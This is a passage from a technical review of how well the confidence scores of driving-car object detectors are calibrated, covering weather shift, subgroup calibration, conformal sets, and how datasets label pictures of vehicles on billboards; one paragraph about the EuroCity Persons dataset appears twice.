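A classifier gives one answer for each image, and the answer is either right or wrong. A detector can return hundreds of boxes, and someone first has to define what counts as a correct box. The usual rule requires the right class and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the box a person drew. A "truck" box with an overlap of 0.48 therefore counts as wrong, even though there is a truck and the detector found most of it.

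The overlap rule is harsher on small objects. A predicted box that is 10 pixels too far to the right can still overlap well with the true box if both are 100 pixels wide, but misses it completely if both are 10 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) concludes that the rule breaks down for tiny objects in drone images, but treats it as stable for cameras on vehicles. It may not be stable for very distant traffic.

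Detection ECE (D-ECE) uses the same formula as ECE but replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) also groups boxes by position and size. Maps made this way show that calibration is generally worse at the edges of the image than in the middle, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

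Precision leaves out the objects that the detector misses, because a missed object has no box or score. Suppose there are 100 trucks and the detector reports 60 boxes, each with a score of 0.95, and 57 are right. Its D-ECE is zero, but it has missed 43 trucks, and recalibration can't recover them.

The result also depends on the reporting threshold, which determines which boxes count, and on other steps after the network has computed its scores, such as removing duplicate boxes.

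### Faults in how researchers tested detectors

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that the usual tests for comparing calibration methods were misleading. Most studies measured calibration on boxes with scores above 0.30 but accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. The two results therefore described different sets of boxes, and neither was necessarily the set a car would use.

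The fixed threshold of 0.30 also favoured some methods. *Cal-DETR* (2023), which calibrates a detector during training, performed best at 0.30, but simple temperature scaling was significantly better at every other threshold Kuzucu and colleagues tried.

The choice of held-out data had an even larger effect. Kuzucu and colleagues tested D-DETR, a query-based detector trained on the standard COCO set of everyday photographs. Its D-ECE was 12.8 percent without correction. Earlier studies had fitted their corrections on images from a different collection. Doing the same with isotonic regression raised the error to 14.2 percent, but fitting it on held-out COCO images lowered it to 1.3 percent. The error was 8.7 percent with Cal-DETR and 0.9 percent with Platt scaling, but rose to 15.6 percent with a variant of label smoothing.

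Some comparisons also used poorly trained detectors. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, D-DETR had a calibration error (D-ECE) of 13.8 percent and Cal-DETR 8.4 percent under the usual training settings. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for longer and on larger images, the errors fell to 2.9 and 4.0 percent, leaving D-DETR, the ordinary detector, slightly better calibrated.

These results strongly support correcting detectors after training. Isotonic regression also seems to work better here than it did for Guo and colleagues, probably because a detector produces many boxes per image and the method has to correct only one score per box.

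Kuzucu and colleagues also object that D-ECE doesn't measure how well a box fits. They propose that the score should equal the expected overlap between the box and a real object, with false boxes counting as zero. For all 14 detectors they tried, isotonic regression reduced the error on this measure, from between 10.6 and 34.4 percent to between 6.7 and 8.9 percent. But a score of 0.8 could then belong to a loosely fitting box that certainly contains a truck, or to a perfectly fitting box that has an 80 percent chance of containing one. A planner that needs the probability of an obstacle therefore can't rely on this score alone.

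### Detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 road images taken on clear days. They then tested them, without any adaptation, on 3,134 images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A box counted as correct if it had the right class and an overlap above 0.5. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which are fast one-stage designs. The ECE in percent:

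| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR (query-based) | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

At night, the YOLO detectors' mean average precision, a standard summary of how well a detector finds and classifies objects, fell by 53 to 58 percent, while their expected calibration error (ECE) improved slightly. This drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with Mahin and colleagues' conclusion that the detectors give reliable scores in all weather conditions.

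The likely explanation is that many of the boxes have very low scores. Mahin and colleagues don't give a minimum score for the boxes they counted. Suppose a detector returns 9,000 boxes with an average score of 0.01, of which 1 percent are right, and 1,000 boxes with an average score of 0.80, of which 70 percent are right. The ECE is only 1 percent over all 10,000 boxes, but it is 10 percent over the 1,000 that might make a car brake. If the YOLO results include many such low scores, they provide little information about calibration near 0.95.

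DETR's high errors may come more from this particular training run than from the type of detector, as the Cityscapes results of Kuzucu and colleagues suggest. DETR was already weak on clear days, with a mean average precision of 0.28 compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the YOLO models. The figures for trucks at night are also uncertain, because the night images contain only 22 trucks.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, looked for the highest confidence threshold at which an unchanged YOLOv8x detector would miss no more than 20 percent of objects on average. They used conformal risk control, which adds a safety margin for the limited number of calibration images. With a threshold chosen on clear-day images, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Choosing a separate threshold for night images brought misses back to 20 percent but produced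 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

A planner could not act on that many false alarms, so Taylor and colleagues propose choosing which boxes to keep based on how many false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. Both studies used YOLOv8 detectors, and together they show that a detector can have a low ECE and still miss many objects.

Kuzucu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with street scenes in artificial fog. Isotonic regression, fitted on clear images, reduced their location-based calibration error in fog from 18.5 to 10.0 percent. The overall detection error, which includes missed objects, stayed at about 69 percent, compared with 57 percent in clear weather.

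### Detectors that place objects in three dimensions

Driving systems need to know where an object is on the road, so many use detectors that output three-dimensional boxes. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested one that uses six cameras and one that uses lidar. Both learned from nuScenes, a collection of city driving scenes. The researchers used 40 percent of its validation images to fit the corrections and the other 60 percent to test them. They then repeated the test on images and lidar data with ten kinds of corruption, such as heavy rain and snow, at three levels of severity. The average D-ECE in percent:

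| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, all classes together | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression, all classes together | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, each class separately | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The lidar detector was the more accurate of the two, but its uncorrected scores were less well calibrated, so measuring distance directly does not guarantee trustworthy scores.

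Beemelmanns and colleagues write that corrected scores were about as good as uncorrected ones on corrupted data. Their figures support this for the camera detector when one correction covers all classes. But separate corrections for each class still removed almost half of the camera detector's error and more than two thirds of the lidar detector's. Separate corrections do better partly because the error measure gives every class equal weight. A single correction mostly fits common objects such as cars, so it can leave large errors in rare classes.

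The team also tried adjusting the score further according to how closely an object resembles those in the training data. A separate model estimates this by comparing the network's internal features for the object with those of correctly detected training objects. Combined with isotonic regression for each class, this correction reduced the error on corrupted camera images only from 7.4 to 7.2 percent. It helped more when the team fitted the corrections in Boston and tested the camera detector in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 percent. Like other checks for unfamiliar images, this method would probably fail to flag a sharp picture of a truck as unfamiliar.

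Calibration methods that act during training did not do well in this test. On normal camera images, Cal-DETR had an error of 9.3 percent, slightly worse than no calibration. Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that its designers developed it for two-dimensional boxes and did not allow for such large differences in how common the classes are.

### Comparing the studies

An ECE of 1.4 percent in one study and 13.0 percent in another may look like a disagreement about bad weather, but the studies measured different things:

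| Study | A box is correct if | Boxes included | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzucu and colleagues (D-ECE) | Right class and overlap of at least 0.5 | Scores above 0.30, or above a threshold chosen for each detector | All boxes together |
| Mahin and colleagues | Right class and overlap above 0.5 | No minimum score stated | All boxes together |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | Right class and centre within 2 metres | Average over 12 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 | Each class counts equally |

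Calibration errors can be compared safely only within a study, and even those comparisons depend on which boxes the study includes. For a braking system, the most useful test would cover only the boxes that can reach the planner, show the result for each class and weather condition, and report missed objects alongside the calibration error.

Results also differ on whether recalibration still helps under distribution shift. It made EVA's calibration worse in the tests by Hekler and colleagues but improved that of both three-dimensional detectors. The direction of the original error probably explains this. EVA was underconfident, so recalibration raised its scores, which were then too high on corrupted images. The three-dimensional detectors were overconfident, so recalibration lowered their scores. Corruption made them even more overconfident, so the correction was in the right direction but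 too small.

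## What a calibrated score promises about one image

Calibration describes groups of detections, not individual ones. Suppose a detector labels 10,000 boxes in a test set "truck", each with a score of 0.95. Of these, 9,500 contain real trucks, 50 contain pictures of trucks, and 450 contain other things, such as buses and shipping containers.

| What the box contains | Boxes | Right if only solid trucks count | Right if pictures count too |
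|---|---|---|---|
| Real truck | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Picture of a truck | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Something else | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| All boxes | 10,000 | 9,500 (95.0%) | 9,550 (95.5%) |

If only solid trucks count, the score is perfectly calibrated, and it is wrong about every picture.

If the people who labelled the test images had marked the pictures "truck", the accuracy would be 95.5 percent. Nobody would notice the half-point difference in a reliability diagram, so the score would look just as well calibrated. But it would describe how often a patch looks like a truck rather than how often there is a truck on the road. An engineer who sees only scores and accuracies can't tell which of the two the labellers meant.

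For a single box, 0.95 is the right probability that the box contains a real truck only if you know nothing else about it. A driver who can also see the billboard's frame and posts would put the probability close to zero.

The errors also tend to occur in consecutive images. At 30 images a second, a billboard that stays in view for two seconds produces 60 boxes, so all 50 errors in the example could come from one drive past one billboard. A commuter who takes that road every morning would encounter the same error each time.

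### Errors hidden in an average

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that a calibrated cancer risk of 0.6 can be wrong for everyone who receives it, if all the people in one half of the group have cancer and only 20 percent of those in the other half do.

They measure this with a quantity called the grouping loss. With squared errors, the average error of a score splits into three parts:

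$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]$$

$S$ is the score, and $Y$ is 1 if the detector is right and 0 if wrong. $C$ is the accuracy among all cases with the same score, and $Q$ is the probability that the detector is right given everything in the image. The first term is the calibration error, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect observer of the image.

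The average squared error for the 10,000 boxes is 0.0475, and the calibration part is zero. Separating the pictures from the other boxes shows a grouping loss of at least 0.0045, almost a tenth of the total error, although the pictures are only half a percent of the boxes. Recalibration can't reduce this loss because it treats all 10,000 boxes alike.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in 15 image classifiers using ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of familiar objects. Within each band of similar scores, they used the networks' internal features to split the images into regions, then compared the regions' accuracy on separate images. Most networks had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated on average, but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another.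 The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The regions seemed to differ in how realistic the images were and in the type of rendition, though this impression came from looking at the images. This difference is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate pictures from objects, because the features apparently contained information that the scores did not reflect. But ImageNet-R counts a painting of an object as that object, so the test measured how well networks recognise what a picture shows. Also, a sharp photograph on a billboard is much more realistic than an origami figure.

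### Calibration within subgroups

One remedy is to require calibration within groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed this idea, which they called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They wanted to protect groups of people from unfair predictions, for example about whether they would repay a loan, but the mathematics applies to any kind of case.

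The designer first chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in the collection and every score $v$, the average true probability is within a small tolerance $\alpha$ of the score:

$$\bigl|\,v - \mathbb{E}[\,p_i^* \mid i \in S,\; x_i = v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for case $i$ and $p_i^*$ is its true probability given the available information. The full definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group. The training algorithm finds a group and a score where the average is off, shifts those scores, and repeats until no such group is left. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the algorithm can start from any existing predictor without making it less accurate overall.

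Suppose one of the groups is "boxes whose lower edge is above the road". In the example, it might contain 60 of the 10,000 boxes, 48 showing pictures and 12 showing real trucks crossing a bridge. The algorithm would lower the score for this group to 12/60, or 0.20, and leave the other boxes at about 0.95. Two pictures at road level would keep their high score, because multicalibration still controls only averages, though over smaller groups.

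It works only if the system can recognise the group from its data. If a real truck and a photograph of it produce exactly the same features, no rule based on those features can put only one of them in a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this limit with a weather forecast, made a year ahead, that gives each of ten days in a city an 80 percent chance of rain. It rains on eight of them. The forecast was far too high for the two sunny days, but nobody could have picked them out in advance. Similarly, a detector can't pick out the group "pictures of trucks" if its input is only a tight crop around the truck. It can recognise the group if the input also shows the frame, the posts and the height above the road.

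The group also has to appear in the data with the right labels. If the test cars never passed a billboard, the algorithm has nothing to correct. If the labellers marked the pictures "truck", all 60 boxes above the road would count as right, so the algorithm would raise their score to 1.

Small groups are a problem even when the labels are right. A calibration set with 1,000 boxes at this score would contain about five pictures. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' theory covers only groups that make up at least a certain share of all cases. Under their first, crude bound, halving that share multiplies the amount of data needed by 64. They then improve the bound, but rare groups still require a lot of data.

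A measure of calibration can also hide a large error in a small group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a common measure weights each group's error by the group's size. The 50 pictures have a calibration error of 0.95, but this falls to less than 0.005 when weighted by their share of the boxes. The paper therefore also reports the largest unweighted error of any group.

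In practice, someone usually has to think of the groups first. The separate corrections for each class that worked well for three-dimensional detectors are a simple form of subgroup calibration, but they don't separate a picture of a truck from a real truck, because both are in the class "truck". *Clustered Calibration* (2025) criticises class-by-class temperature scaling for overlooking groups within classes, and warns that multicalibration can miss groups nobody chose. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, gives the need to specify groups by hand as one reason industry has made little use of multicalibration. After the L9 crash, an engineer could easily think of billboards, but would be more likely to overlook a photograph of a van on the back of a lorry or a mural on a tunnel wall.

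### When people disagree about the label

So far, each box has had one correct label, even if the labellers could choose the wrong one. But some images have no agreed label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when engineers calibrate on the majority's label and ignore the other labels.

They first constructed a data set of points in three clusters. People would agree completely about two of the clusters. In the middle one, 70 percent would choose class 1 and 30 percent class 2, so the majority label is always class 1. They trained a small network on the majority labels, applied three standard corrections and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) in two ways. The results in percent:

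| Correction | Error against majority labels | Error against the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 6.26 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11 | 9.64 |
| Platt scaling | 0.68 | 9.70 |
| Histogram binning | 1.32 | 9.65 |

Every correction improved the usual measure and worsened the other. In the middle cluster, the ideal score for class 1 is 0.70, but every majority label there is class 1, so the loss is lowest when the score is 1. Temperature scaling gave a temperature of 0.62, which raised scores that were already too high.

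For real images, Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They fitted corrections on half of the images and tested them on the other half. The table gives the error against the full spread of labels, in percent:

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.97 | 4.99 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority label | 4.29 | 4.48 |
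| Temperature scaling | All labels | 1.51 | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | One person's label per image, chosen at random | 1.45 | 0.81 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority label, softened | 1.57 | 2.37 |
| Dirichlet calibration | All labels | 1.25 | 0.72 |

Dirichlet calibration recombines all the logits, much like matrix scaling. When fitted to majority labels, it did slightly worse than temperature scaling, with an error of 4.46 percent for the ResNet-50. The error depended more on what the labels measured than on how flexible the correction was.

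The most practical remedy is to keep one randomly chosen person's label for each image. Over many images, these labels reflect the disagreement in the right proportions, provided nobody edits them afterwards to remove it. This costs no more than ordinary labelling.

The method softens the labels without any information about disagreement. It takes the network's average lack of confidence in the majority label and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and an average confidence of 80 percent, the target becomes 0.82 for the majority label and 0.02 for each of the others. This assumes that the network's average lack of confidence roughly matches how often people disagree, which isn't always true. On a set of skin images, the method cut one network's error from 18.7 to 9.3 percent but another's only from 17.0 to 15.5 percent. The skin results are also weaker evidence because Tao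 and colleagues simulated the dermatologists' disagreement from typical confusion rates between diagnoses.

A billboard is different because people read it easily. If 51 people see the whole scene, nearly all will say there is a billboard over the road. If they see only the patch inside the detector's box and are asked what it depicts, nearly all will say "truck". Neither question produces the disagreement that Tao and colleagues' remedies use. If a team's instructions were unclear, some labellers might mark pictures as trucks and others might not. Calibration on all their labels could then give the billboard a score of 0.6, but that would be the share of labellers who thought pictures counted as trucks, not the probability of an obstacle.

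### Ensembles and dropout sampling

Another measure of uncertainty might reveal the problem when the score can't. An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Engineers average the networks' scores and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Dropout sampling is a similar method that takes less computing. One network processes the same image several times, with a different random part of its features switched off each time.

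The usual way to measure disagreement relies on entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and rises as the scores spread over several classes. The entropy of the average prediction, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, gives the amount that comes from disagreement. Take five networks that only decide between "truck" and "not a truck":

| Truck scores of the five networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
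|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

A sharp picture of a truck would probably give results like those in the top row. All five networks learned from the same images and labels, and none learned to distinguish pictures of trucks from real ones, so nothing in their training would make them disagree. They might disagree if the billboard were unusual in some other way, such as being lit from below at night, but they might also disagree about a real truck in the same light.

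Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that disagreement measures uncertainty about the networks' parameters, which shrinks as the training data grows. With unlimited data this uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. In their demonstration with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the classifier's uncertainty became worse at revealing unfamiliar images as the number of training images grew. By the same logic, training an ensemble on another million photographs of real trucks would make its networks agree more about the billboard.

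Beemelmanns and colleagues tried an ensemble of six networks and dropout sampling with six passes on their three-dimensional detectors. Neither method improved calibration. The camera detector's calibration error was 8.6 percent without them, 9.1 percent with the ensemble and 9.5 percent with dropout sampling. Both methods also made object detection less accurate. Part of the reason is that merging the boxes from six runs often combined small objects that stood close together. The result is therefore a poor guide to how ensembles of plain classifiers would perform, and the tests did not include depictions.

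### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Other methods, known as out-of-distribution detection, try to recognise images that differ from the training data. Some flag an image if its highest score or logit is low, so a billboard with a truck score of 0.95 passes. Others measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, but this distance is probably small for a sharp picture of a truck.

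Li and colleagues found that methods for detecting unfamiliar images, whether based on scores and logits or on features, often fail even when those images look quite different to a person. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and set the detection threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. Methods based on scores or logits then missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that doesn't require features that separate dogs from cats. They then showed it dogs. A method based on features rated a random dog as less familiar than a random image from the training classes only 54 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent.

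A better distance measure wouldn't solve this. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using examples of both, an advantage no real alarm would have. It still ranked more than 5 percent of pairs wrongly on a difficult set, even with features from the largest network they tried.

Whether a network should raise an alarm at the billboard depends on what the label "truck" means. Researchers distinguish covariate shift, where images look different but keep their labels, from semantic shift, where new kinds of object appear. Li and colleagues count a change from photographs to cartoons as covariate shift, and a good network should still recognise the objects. If "truck" means "looks like a truck", the billboard is covariate shift at most, and the network is right to stay confident. But if it means "solid truck", the billboard is a new kind of object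 and the network should raise an alarm. No alarm can suit both meanings, because the image is the same.

One remedy is to add a class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. They conclude that such a class works only if the training examples resemble what the system will meet, which they say is often unrealistic in driving. This is a strong objection to a class for everything unexpected, but a much weaker one to a class for pictures of vehicles, since these have a lot in common and engineers can collect them in advance.

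### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, applied it to a driving detector. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Choose the share of errors to allow, $\alpha$, for example 0.05.
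2. Run the network on $n$ labelled images it did not train on. For each one, compute a penalty of 1 minus the score of the correct class.
3. Sort the penalties and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 999 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 950th smallest.
4. For a new image, include every class whose penalty would be no larger than that.

If the new image comes from the same population as the calibration images, its penalty is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the 950 smallest is therefore at least 95 percent. In general:

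$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for the new image and $Y_{n+1}$ is its correct class. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated.

If the 950th penalty is 0.80, the set includes every class with a score of at least 0.20. An uncertain patch with scores of 0.55 for "truck" and 0.40 for "bus" gets both labels. The billboard, with 0.95 for "truck" and 0.05 shared between "bus" and "sign", gets only "truck".

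If the list of classes doesn't include "picture of a truck", no prediction set can contain the right answer for the 50 pictures of trucks. This does not break the guarantee, because the guarantee is an average over all images. It allows about 500 errors among 10,000 patches, and the 50 pictures would account for only a tenth of those.

Adding the class "picture of a truck" and lowering the allowed error rate helps, but it can make the prediction sets much longer. With $\alpha = 0.001$, about 10 errors are allowed per 10,000 boxes, so most of the 50 pictures would need a set that includes the new class. If the network gives that class a score of only 0.01, the set must include every class that scores at least 0.01. Real trucks with the same scores would get the same long sets. Engineers could instead calibrate each class separately, which gives pictures their own guarantee. Ries and colleagues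 cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration examples per class, which would take 200,000 boxes at 50 pictures per 10,000. A detector that couldn't tell trucks from pictures of trucks would then often report that uncertainty by returning "truck or picture of a truck".

Ries and colleagues tested class sets on KITTI, a collection of German street scenes, with $\alpha = 0.01$. Their methods add classes to the set, from the highest score down, until the scores sum to a threshold. One method returned 3.5 classes on average. Another, which penalises long sets, returned 1.8, and its sets contained the right class 99.85 percent of the time. This was an easy test, because the detector already classified more than 99 percent of objects correctly. The team left out two harder collections because they expected the sets to become too large. They warn that the guarantee may fail if weather, lighting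 or sensors change after calibration. A longer set wouldn't necessarily warn that a truck is only a picture on a billboard, since the next class would often be "bus", which is also a solid object.

### Tests with pictures on billboards

The closest direct evidence concerns stop signs, not trucks. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced simulated scenes in which a car passes a billboard with a stop sign on it or follows a truck carrying traffic lights. The car stopped in dangerous places, such as the middle of an intersection or a motorway.

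Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, used these scenes to test alarms for unusual situations. Their own method compares features from a large general-purpose vision network with those from a database of normal drives. One version compares small patches of the image and another compares whole objects. They also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, whether each scene was normal. The share of images that triggered an alarm, in percent:

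| Method | Stop sign on a billboard | Normal images in the same test | Truck carrying traffic lights | Strange objects on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 3 | 30 | 62 |
| Patches | 4 | 33 | 37 | 57 |
| Whole objects | 17 | 11 | 54 | 37 |

The patch method raised more alarms on normal images than on the billboards. Ronecker and colleagues explain that it mainly reacts to unfamiliar objects, while billboards and stop signs both appear in normal scenes and only their combination is odd. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that, on the same scenes, comparing descriptions of the detected objects did not beat GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, perhaps because a list containing "stop sign" and "billboard" looks ordinary.

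GPT-4o failed in a different way. In one case it identified the billboard, described it as a useful safety reminder and classified the scene as normal. Its description of the picture was correct but left out the risk that a car might act on the billboard. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so its 12 percent result is a poor guide to what they could do.

These results support the view that alarms for unfamiliar images fail to flag familiar objects in the wrong place. However, the results come from a simulator, and a stop sign on a billboard differs importantly from a truck on one because real stop signs are also flat. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve photographing real and printed trucks at the same apparent size and in the same light, then comparing ensembles, dropout sampling, alarms and conformal sets on both.

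## Why a picture of a truck is scored as a truck

Detectors learn what trucks look like from photographs. Training rewards them for using any pattern that trucks have and other objects lack, such as the outline of a cab and cargo box, the spacing of the wheels, or the colours of glass and rubber. The truck's depth and its distance from the camera matter only as far as they change the pixels.

An advertiser's photograph of a real truck preserves these patterns. It could have been a training image, and the billboard is in effect a large print of it. Printing leaves traces, such as ink dots, but the car's camera is usually too far away to record them. For example, if the pictured truck is 2.5 metres wide and 60 metres ahead, and the camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, the truck is about 70 pixels wide. Each pixel then covers 3.6 centimetres of the billboard, so dots a few millimetres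 across blur together.

The advertiser only wanted drivers to recognise the vehicle in the picture at a glance. The picture is therefore not an adversarial example, which is an image that someone has altered, often in ways people can't see, to make a network fail. It may also resemble the images the network was trained on.

People recognise the pictured truck too, but they also notice the frame and posts. A detector could do the same, because the features it computes for a box usually draw on some of the surrounding pixels. But training will make it use the frame only if this lowers the loss, which requires training images of trucks inside frames that are labelled as something other than "truck".

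Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, tested how much a commercial driver-assistance camera, the Mobileye 630 PRO, relied on colour and surroundings. It accepted projected road signs in colours that no real sign has, as well as signs that appeared on the leaves of a tree. They conclude that the camera recognises signs by their shape. They also show example images in which common detectors mark people in advertisements as pedestrians. The results suggest that a picture can be detected as the real thing even with poor colours and in an absurd place, but the tests involved one product and a few signs on a closed road, and a sign's shape is much simpler than a truck's.

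### How datasets label pictures of objects

Whether a detector learns to accept or reject pictures depends largely on the instructions that labellers received. These instructions differ a lot.

PASCAL VOC is an older, influential set of photographs in 20 classes. Hays reproduces its 2011 guidelines in *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*. Labellers were to include objects in pictures, posters and signs if they were photorealistic, but not cartoons or symbols. The class "car" included vans, and even toys that looked just like real cars, so a labeller following these rules would have drawn a box around the small van on the Li Auto billboard and called it a car. For a detector trained on such labels, a high score for the billboard is correct.

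Google's Open Images is much larger, with 14.6 million boxes in its training set. Labellers flagged 5.45 percent of these boxes, or nearly 800,000, as containing what *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes as "a depiction such as a cartoon, drawing, or statue". A flagged box keeps its class, so a drawing of a truck is still labelled "truck". A developer who trains on the classes without the flags teaches the detector to give depictions the same class as the real objects.

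The flag isn't quite suited to driving systems, either. Its definition doesn't mention photographs, so labellers may have labelled photographs on billboards inconsistently. The definition also mentions statues, but these are solid, and a car should brake for one that has fallen onto the road.

Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) used a stricter rule for *CityPersons*, a dataset of street scenes for training pedestrian detectors. They asked labellers to search each image for "fake humans", such as people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and to mark them as regions to ignore. The dataset has 5,000 images from 27 cities, with about 35,000 people and 13,000 ignored regions.

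*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) describes a set of images from 31 European cities in which depictions and reflections have their own class. Developers can then decide whether to treat a poster as background, a separate class to detect, or a region to ignore.

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) describes a set of images from 31 European cities in which depictions and reflections have their own class. Developers can then decide whether to treat a poster as background, as a separate thing to detect, or as a region to ignore.

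Road signs need a different rule, because real ones are also flat. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019), labellers marked an object as a "dummy" if it looked like a sign but wasn't one, such as a sticker on a car or a reflection. A stop sign on a billboard would fit this definition. They used another mark, "included", for a sign that is part of a bigger sign. Some of these are real, so a detector can't simply reject every sign inside a larger panel. Labellers also saw some of each sign's surroundings, which a network given only a tight crop would not have.

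| Dataset | What labellers do with a picture of an object | What this teaches a detector |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2011 | Label it as the object if it is photorealistic | Pictures count |
| Open Images | Label it as the object and add a flag | Pictures count, unless the developer uses the flag |
| CityPersons | Mark it as a region to ignore | Nothing |
| EuroCity Persons | Give it a separate class | Depends on how the developer uses the class |
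| Mapillary traffic signs | Mark a false sign as a "dummy" | Depends on how the developer uses the mark |

More recent driving datasets also have three-dimensional boxes. According to Hays, Argoverse 2 has them for every road user within 5 metres of the area where cars can drive. A labeller working from lidar points sees a billboard as a thin panel, so there is no truck to box. A detector trained on these boxes would therefore be penalised for reporting a truck there, as long as the training drives pass billboards and the training program treats unlabelled places as empty.

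Waymo's public dataset labels lidar data and camera images separately. The camera labels are boxes around the visible parts of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The people who draw these boxes can see a picture of a truck in the camera image, so they need a rule for whether to label it, even if lidar labeling could do without one.

### Why an ignored region teaches nothing

Ignoring a poster sounds like a way of teaching a detector to ignore posters, but it has no such effect. The training loss is a sum over many places in the image:

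$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(s_i, y_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score at place $i$, $y_i$ is the label, $\ell$ is the penalty for that score and $w_i$ is the weight of the example. For an ignored region, the weight is zero. Take a detector with a sigmoid score for "truck" and a picture of a truck in the training image:

| Label of the picture | Loss if the score is 0.95 | Loss if the score is 0.05 | Effect of training on the score |
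|---|---|---|---|
| "Truck" | 0.05 | 3.00 | Raises it |
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | None |
| Background | 3.00 | 0.05 | Lowers it |

An ignored picture's score does not affect the loss, so the picture does not change the detector's weights. The detector therefore scores it using only what it has learned from other examples. Those include thousands of real trucks that look much like the picture, so the score will probably be high.

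Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to ignore some regions. In another pedestrian dataset, labellers had marked places where they could not tell whether there was a person, and groups in which they could not separate individuals. Treating these regions as background gives the network confusing examples. When the researchers excluded them from the training samples, their detector's average miss rate fell from 12.7 to 11.4 percent. But labellers can usually recognise a poster, so ignoring posters discards information the labellers already have.

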